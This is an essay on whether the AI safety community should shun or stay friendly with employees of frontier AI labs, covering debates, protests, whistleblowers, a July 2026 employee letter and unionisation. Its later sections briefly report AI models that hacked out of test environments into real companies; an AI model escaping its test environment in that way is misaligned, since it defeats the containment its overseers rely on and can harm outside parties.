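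Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so a large share of humanity's chances depends on Plan C. He thinks SURA would wreck those chances, because Plan C needs the leading companies to take alignment seriously. If everyone who worries about alignment quits, either a less careful company takes the lead, or the decision whether to pause falls to people who never saw much need for a pause.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the overall chance of survival depends on Plan C's prospects. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening, and humanity survives 90 percent of the time with a pause and 50 percent of the time under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is then 54 percent. If SURA raises the chance of a pause to 15 percent but cuts survival under Plan C to 45 percent, the overall chance falls to about 52 percent.

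Now suppose that Plan C had only a 10 percent chance of success, and that SURA cuts that chance by the same proportion, to 9 percent. The overall chance of success rises from 18 percent to about 21 percent. Someone who thinks alignment under race conditions is almost impossible therefore has good reason to favour SURA, even if Alexander is right that it damages Plan C.

But Alexander also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely, which would make it a mistake on either set of numbers. Mowshowitz disagrees and expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans, though he accepts that an extreme form could hurt Plan C. He grants that a global pause probably won't happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he doesn't think every person or group has to prepare for both plans just because the world as a whole should.

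Irving objects to the definition because a unilateral pause can include a plan for what happens if the race continues. A company could stop training frontier models on terms it sets for itself, see whether others follow, and resume if they don't. He also disputes that it would be easier to get companies to promise a pause on condition that others join, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which companies rarely do. Irving's proposal addresses Alexander's worry about companies better than Alexander's worry about employees, because a company can restart a training run, but someone who has resigned in protest may not get the job back.

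Buterin, who claims only medium confidence, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, a principle he credits partly to Alexander's own earlier writing. Plan C fails this test because any group that believes it is the good one could use the same reasoning to race. He thinks the plan is in practice the same as the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race, though much gentler in tone. The labs' history supports him. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's founders wanted a safer company than OpenAI, and all three labs ended up racing each other.

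Plan C also needs a lead long enough to use. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sides with Alexander, arguing that safety measures such as extra monitoring and delays cost money, and only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. (Mechanize, which was recruiting software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.) CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spare. If that is right, Plan C means accepting years of racing in exchange for a few weeks of careful work, unless AI models can do alignment research extraordinarily fast by then.

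### An army or a second militia

Alexander replied to Buterin with several analogies, and Pace countered with his own. Each pair shows a different disagreement about the labs.

Alexander thinks war is evil, but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace imagines that drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and that another group of citizens arms to do it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Alexander and Pace disagree about whether a careful lab defends people against a threat or adds a second one. Both descriptions partly fit Anthropic. Its rivals would go on building AI without it, just as Russia would go on fighting if Ukraine's soldiers deserted. But Ukrainians want their army to defend them, and nobody outside Anthropic gave it permission to take the risk of building AI on everyone's behalf.

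Alexander also supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't want their candidates to drop out and hand the election to the Republicans. Pace's last example is an employee of an AI safety company that decides to build a doomsday device, like its competitor, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Alexander and Pace disagree here about how much better the world would be if the careful side won. The election is a decent comparison if Anthropic would halve the risk of extinction, but the doomsday device is closer if it would cut the risk from 50 percent to 49.

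Alexander thinks a country should not give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace imagines a world where firing more than 100 bombs would kill everyone, and a third country builds a stockpile so that it can threaten extinction before its rival does. The question in that world is whether matching a rival's weapon restrains the rival or just creates another way for everyone to die.

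Alexander's and Pace's analogies also differ in what the reader can do. Alexander's voter and soldier can't make the other side stop. In two of Pace's examples, the reader runs a government that has already foiled the first group and only has to decide what to do about the second. The AI safety community is closer to Alexander's position, since it can't shut down any lab. It can condemn them all equally, but the condemnation will hurt most at the lab whose staff care what the community thinks, which is often Anthropic. So a stigma meant for the whole industry could work rather like the one-sided surrender that Alexander fears. This matters less if Adler's colleagues are right about which company is the most dangerous.

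### What disagreement means for blame

People who know the field well and share many of the same fears disagree about whether working at a lab can be justified, so holding a safety job at one is weak evidence of bad character. The job could still be the wrong one to take. A doctor who diagnoses carefully but prescribes the wrong drug has made a serious mistake without deserving much blame.

Still, disagreement about the risk is a poor excuse for putting other people in danger. If competent engineers couldn't agree on whether a bridge would collapse, nobody should open it to traffic. Lab safety staff can answer that someone will build advanced AI anyway and that they are there to make it safer. That answer is much less convincing from capabilities researchers, who are helping to build it sooner.

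Lab employees who are at fault are more likely to be negligent than malicious. The law often holds people responsible for harm they didn't intend. For example, a seller can be liable for a false statement made in good faith. Negligence depends on how much care someone took. Carlsmith published his reasons and fears for others to criticize, so he has a better defence than the apparently incurious Anthropic developer at the conference party.

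A stigma on everyone at the labs would treat those two people alike. Someone who knows a lab employee personally can do better by asking what the company would have to do to make them quit. If the employee has never thought about it, it seems fair to think less of them.

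## Whether distance or contact changes what employees do

A person can ask a lab employee what would make them quit only if the two still talk. Many people in the AI safety community think such conversations achieve more than shunning would. Elmore and others think these conversations mostly change the person outside the lab rather than the employee.

### The case for staying friendly

Alexander defended good relations with the labs four years before he attacked SURA. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), he imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil executives and environmentalists went to the same parties, and said that AI safety worked like this. Readers kept asking him why the movement wasn't more hostile, even if that only meant glaring a little at friends who went into capabilities research.

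Alexander thought hostility would do too much harm. The labs funded safety teams and gave them access to their latest models. Most AI researchers outside the safety field liked AI research, and might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Shame would also do the most damage to the companies "most capable of feeling shame", which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies like Facebook that cared less would take the lead. Alexander asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044, though he admitted that he had made up the dates and that a thirty-year delay might change the answer.

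Some of this looks less convincing now, since OpenAI's alignment team later struggled to get the computing power the company had promised it. The essay also conflates slowing AI down with being unfriendly to the people who build it. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace thought the people around her were wrong to take so little interest in slowing down, and someone can agree with her and stay friends with people who build AI.

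*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, adds that safety and capabilities researchers mix because both want a technological utopia. That should make persuasion easier, because a safety researcher may only have to argue for building AI later, while an environmentalist has to convince an oil engineer to stop producing oil altogether.

Blame can spoil that conversation. *Do you work at an AI lab?* told employees to stop deceiving themselves, and one reply compared this to telling an atheist that he already knows Jesus is God and resists only because he is attached to sin. People find such claims about their own minds irritating, and often the claims are false. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* goes further and advises against unsolicited criticism of anyone's career. Its author finds such criticism grating because critics rarely understand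 the person's circumstances, and would rather they asked why someone took a job.

Several commenters agreed about the tone but not about keeping quiet. One pointed out that the same reasoning would shield a friend in cigarette advertising from criticism, and would have shielded people at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to EA causes before it collapsed in a fraud. This commenter thought that employees acting in good faith need to know that their friends consider the work harmful. Friends also learn something from the employees' answers, because a person who has no reply to an obvious objection is harder to trust. I find this a convincing reason to be franker with friends at the labs, but it isn't a reason to have fewer such friends.

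Friends also hear things that strangers don't. Soon after OpenAI's non-disparagement terms became news in 2024, Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that he knew from private information that Anthropic had made similar agreements. He said it had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticize the company and never to reveal the promise. An Anthropic co-founder replied that the company had been removing such terms since 1 June and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. The co-founder called some earlier agreements "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee answered that theirs had been very explicit, and later reported that Anthropic had released them from it entirely.

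Habryka supports stigma for frontier development and still got the information, so informants don't seem to need a critic's approval, only some confidence that the critic will be careful. In the same thread, a current employee explained that staff could report breaches of Anthropic's safety policy anonymously, and that reports could bypass the responsible officer and go to Daniela Amodei. A reader objected that she was a poor choice to receive complaints about the chief executive, her brother Dario, and the employee agreed to suggest adding another board member. The concession was small, but getting it required talking to Anthropic's staff.

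### Which way influence runs

Elmore thinks people who stay friendly with the labs change more than the labs do. In her farewell post to the EA Forum, she called herself a hypocrite for telling people they couldn't influence AI companies from within while she was still trying to influence EA from within. She said she would no longer go to parties where she had to be nice to lab employees and they could feel included in safety work. One reader doubted her overall conclusion but agreed that conformity and fear of social risk were the main reasons people didn't object more openly to lab jobs.

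Another reader replied that they had donated $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier posts. That counts against her argument, because it means she had been influencing EA from within after all. Friends can also influence each other. An employee might become more worried about extinction over dinners with a friend, while the friend becomes less willing to criticize Anthropic in public.

A lab employee probably influences an outside friend more than the friend influences the employee, because the employee can offer job referrals and inside news while the friend can offer little besides company and approval. *What just happened?*, an essay about the record of alignment research, describes almost all capabilities researchers as steered mainly by local incentives and power. If that is right, an outside friend has little influence over them, and a disapproving stranger has even less.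 The essay describes alignment researchers as much more earnest about their effect on the world. They are easier to influence through either friendship or disapproval, but their departure would slow the labs less.

Elmore writes in her post that she won't be friends with anyone who works for a lab, but that they can always contact her if they want to disclose something or need help leaving. This keeps some of the benefit of contact, at least for people who have already made up their minds. An employee who is only uneasy has nothing to disclose yet and isn't ready to leave, so they would have to work through their doubts with someone else, most likely a colleague.

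### Protest outside the offices

Protesters appeal to employees without befriending them. On 22 February 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney, members of StopAI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, planned to argue in court that the danger from AI made the blockade necessary, but a jury convicted her and she was sentenced to jail. A court also barred her from coming within 20 yards of the offices, which makes it hard for her to talk to people who work there. Gazetteer SF reported that StopAI, which wants a permanent international ban on AI development, had struggled to win support in the city despite growing public anger about data centres.

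Guido Reichstadter, also of StopAI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 1 September 2025, taking only water, electrolytes and vitamins. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) lists his three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to help halt the global race, and that Dario Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter appealed to employees as well as managers. He told a fellow striker the story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if Abraham could find ten righteous people there, and said he wanted to see whether Anthropic had ten people of integrity.

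Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same. He stopped within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Reichstadter never got a reply from Amodei. He stopped after 30 days because his body was beginning to shut down, he told Gazetteer SF.

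Some supporters on LessWrong had hoped that a man on hunger strike at Anthropic's entrance would start an argument inside the company, because so many employees cared about safety. A sceptic on the EA Forum expected him to attract attention only from people who already agreed with him. If the strike did start an argument among the staff, nobody seems to have described it in public. The month-long strike may have unsettled people who said nothing, but it produced no visible concession.

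Two months later, on 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an internal alert that an activist associated with StopAI had expressed interest in physically harming employees. The company told staff to stay inside, to remove their badges when they left, and to avoid wearing its logo. StopAI said it had expelled the man, one of its co-founders, earlier that week. By its account, he had assaulted a member who wouldn't give him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence. The group had then warned the police and the major AI companies.

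PauseAI US also condemned the threat and stressed that it was a separate organization. Its volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law, and its organizers turn away signs that could suggest violence, such as pictures of blood. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that, after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, both groups again condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI disclosed in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there.

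Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* (2025) links the November threat to the claim that OpenAI is going to kill everyone. One man's crisis is weak evidence for that link, and his own group reported him. Even so, an employee who has just taken off their badge for safety is unlikely to stop and discuss ethics with a stranger at the door. Campaigners who want to reach lab staff in person have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to avoid anything that looks like a threat.

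### What moved the people who spoke out

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. He said he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He based this on what he had seen of his employer, not on outside pressure. Friends in the AI safety community admired his refusal, which may have made it easier to bear.

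Later that year Kokotajlo and other current and former lab employees published a letter asking for the freedom to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their charges thin, but noted that this might be because, as the letter said, agreements with the company forbade them from saying more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers. It offers much less protection to other employees or to someone who goes straight to the public. Members of Congress proposed a broader federal law in 2025.

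Jacob Coxon took his criticism directly to the public in September 2026, writing that neither of his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilization, and that Anthropic staff understood it well but were trying to reach superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what its employees believed. Nolan reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were more concerned. Marks also pointed to AI models that had recently hacked out of test environments and into real companies.

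All three described the companies and the technology. In the remarks that Nolan quotes, none of them credited a friend, a protester or a fear of disgrace. Any of these could still have played a part, because someone who quits partly because old friends have become distant would have every reason to talk about recklessness instead. The episode does show the value of someone who stays. Hubinger's admission was news because he still worked at Anthropic, and a stigma that judged people by employer would count against him too.

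Cases like these can't isolate the effect of stigma. The same employees had worried friends, read critics and watched models escape from tests, and nobody can know what they would have done without one of these influences. The cases also include only people who spoke. Nobody has counted the employees who kept quiet for fear of a manager or a lawyer, or the people who never applied because a friend would have thought less of them. If stigma works mainly by putting people off applying, cases like these would not show its successes.

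Fear inside the labs can be vague. One researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind remembered being scared of angering people enough to get fired, even when he hardly minded whether he left. Another safety researcher, still at Google DeepMind, preferred to argue in internal channels, where outsiders wouldn't see it, because public dissent might lead senior managers to see safety staff as troublemakers.

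### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that lab employees published in July 2026, provides evidence from many employees rather than single cases. It had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web published *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down if that became necessary, a much weaker request than asking anyone to stop. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, according to Fortune (2026), so employees who signed were often agreeing with their own leaders.

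Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Anthropic's staff signed at about three times OpenAI's rate and five times Google DeepMind's. This could be read as evidence that friendly contact influences employees, because Anthropic has the closest ties to the AI safety community, or that stigma does, because Elmore and others have aimed some of their harshest criticism at Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic hired more people who were already worried.

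The explanations that came with the letter were about events. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in capabilities. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, blamed a "deadly race" and said surviving it would take coordination.

Employees have had more effect on their companies' politics, at least by their own account. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a further $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group, which some of the company's researchers had attacked in public. Staff also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. It said its positions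 came mainly from what it was seeing in its own technology.

Curi traces the researchers' power to their scarcity, since a company that pays someone a fortune to stay has to care whether they are happy. Outside disapproval could add to that power if it made the threat to leave more believable. But it would waste that power if the critics inside left and the company no longer had to listen to them. Employees are also limited in how freely they can act. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called mishandling sensitive information.

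### Refusing tasks and forming unions

Around the time Coxon resigned, people on LessWrong were debating whether employees should refuse harmful work and wait to be fired. Supporters argued that firing a respected colleague for a moral objection would embarrass the company in front of other staff, and that objectors who stayed would keep less scrupulous people from filling their posts. One early OpenAI employee had joined with a private commitment to do nothing harmful, including capabilities work, and had kept it. But this person had an easygoing manager and an established reputation, and thought the experience was unusual.

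Critics thought a company could instead give the objector a meaningless job, wait for an unrelated mistake and fire them for it. Safety researchers would also rarely receive a task so plainly wrong that refusing it would make news. And a community can easily verify that someone has resigned, but it is harder to tell whether someone who claims to be resisting from inside is just collecting a salary. That last problem is serious for anyone deciding whom to admire. Refusal seems most promising for a sought-after engineer with an obvious capabilities task, and much less so for a junior member of a safety team.

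Employees can refuse more safely as a group than alone. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's employees in Britain voted to unionize, the first at a frontier lab to do so, according to the newsletter Obsolete. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reported that they wanted to stop the company from supplying AI for military use. The same month, Meta employees started a petition against the company collecting data from their computers to train AI, and more than 1,600 signed. Employees evidently will organize against an AI company's plans, but these campaigns were about military use and their own privacy, so they are weak evidence of whether employees would organize over extinction risk.

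A union might not share the safety community's priorities. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* who had talked to employees at major labs thought that, overall, they worried less about safety than their managers did. Marks's remark about senior staff suggests the same. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* objected that labs would stop hiring safety-minded people if they came to expect those employees to slow the company down. Stigma carries a similar risk, since a recruiter might avoid candidates whose friends are likely to talk them into leaving.

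Lab employees can bargain because companies can't yet train better models without them, but the employees are working to make that possible. *Obsolete* warns that if they succeed, they will lose their leverage before the rest of us do.
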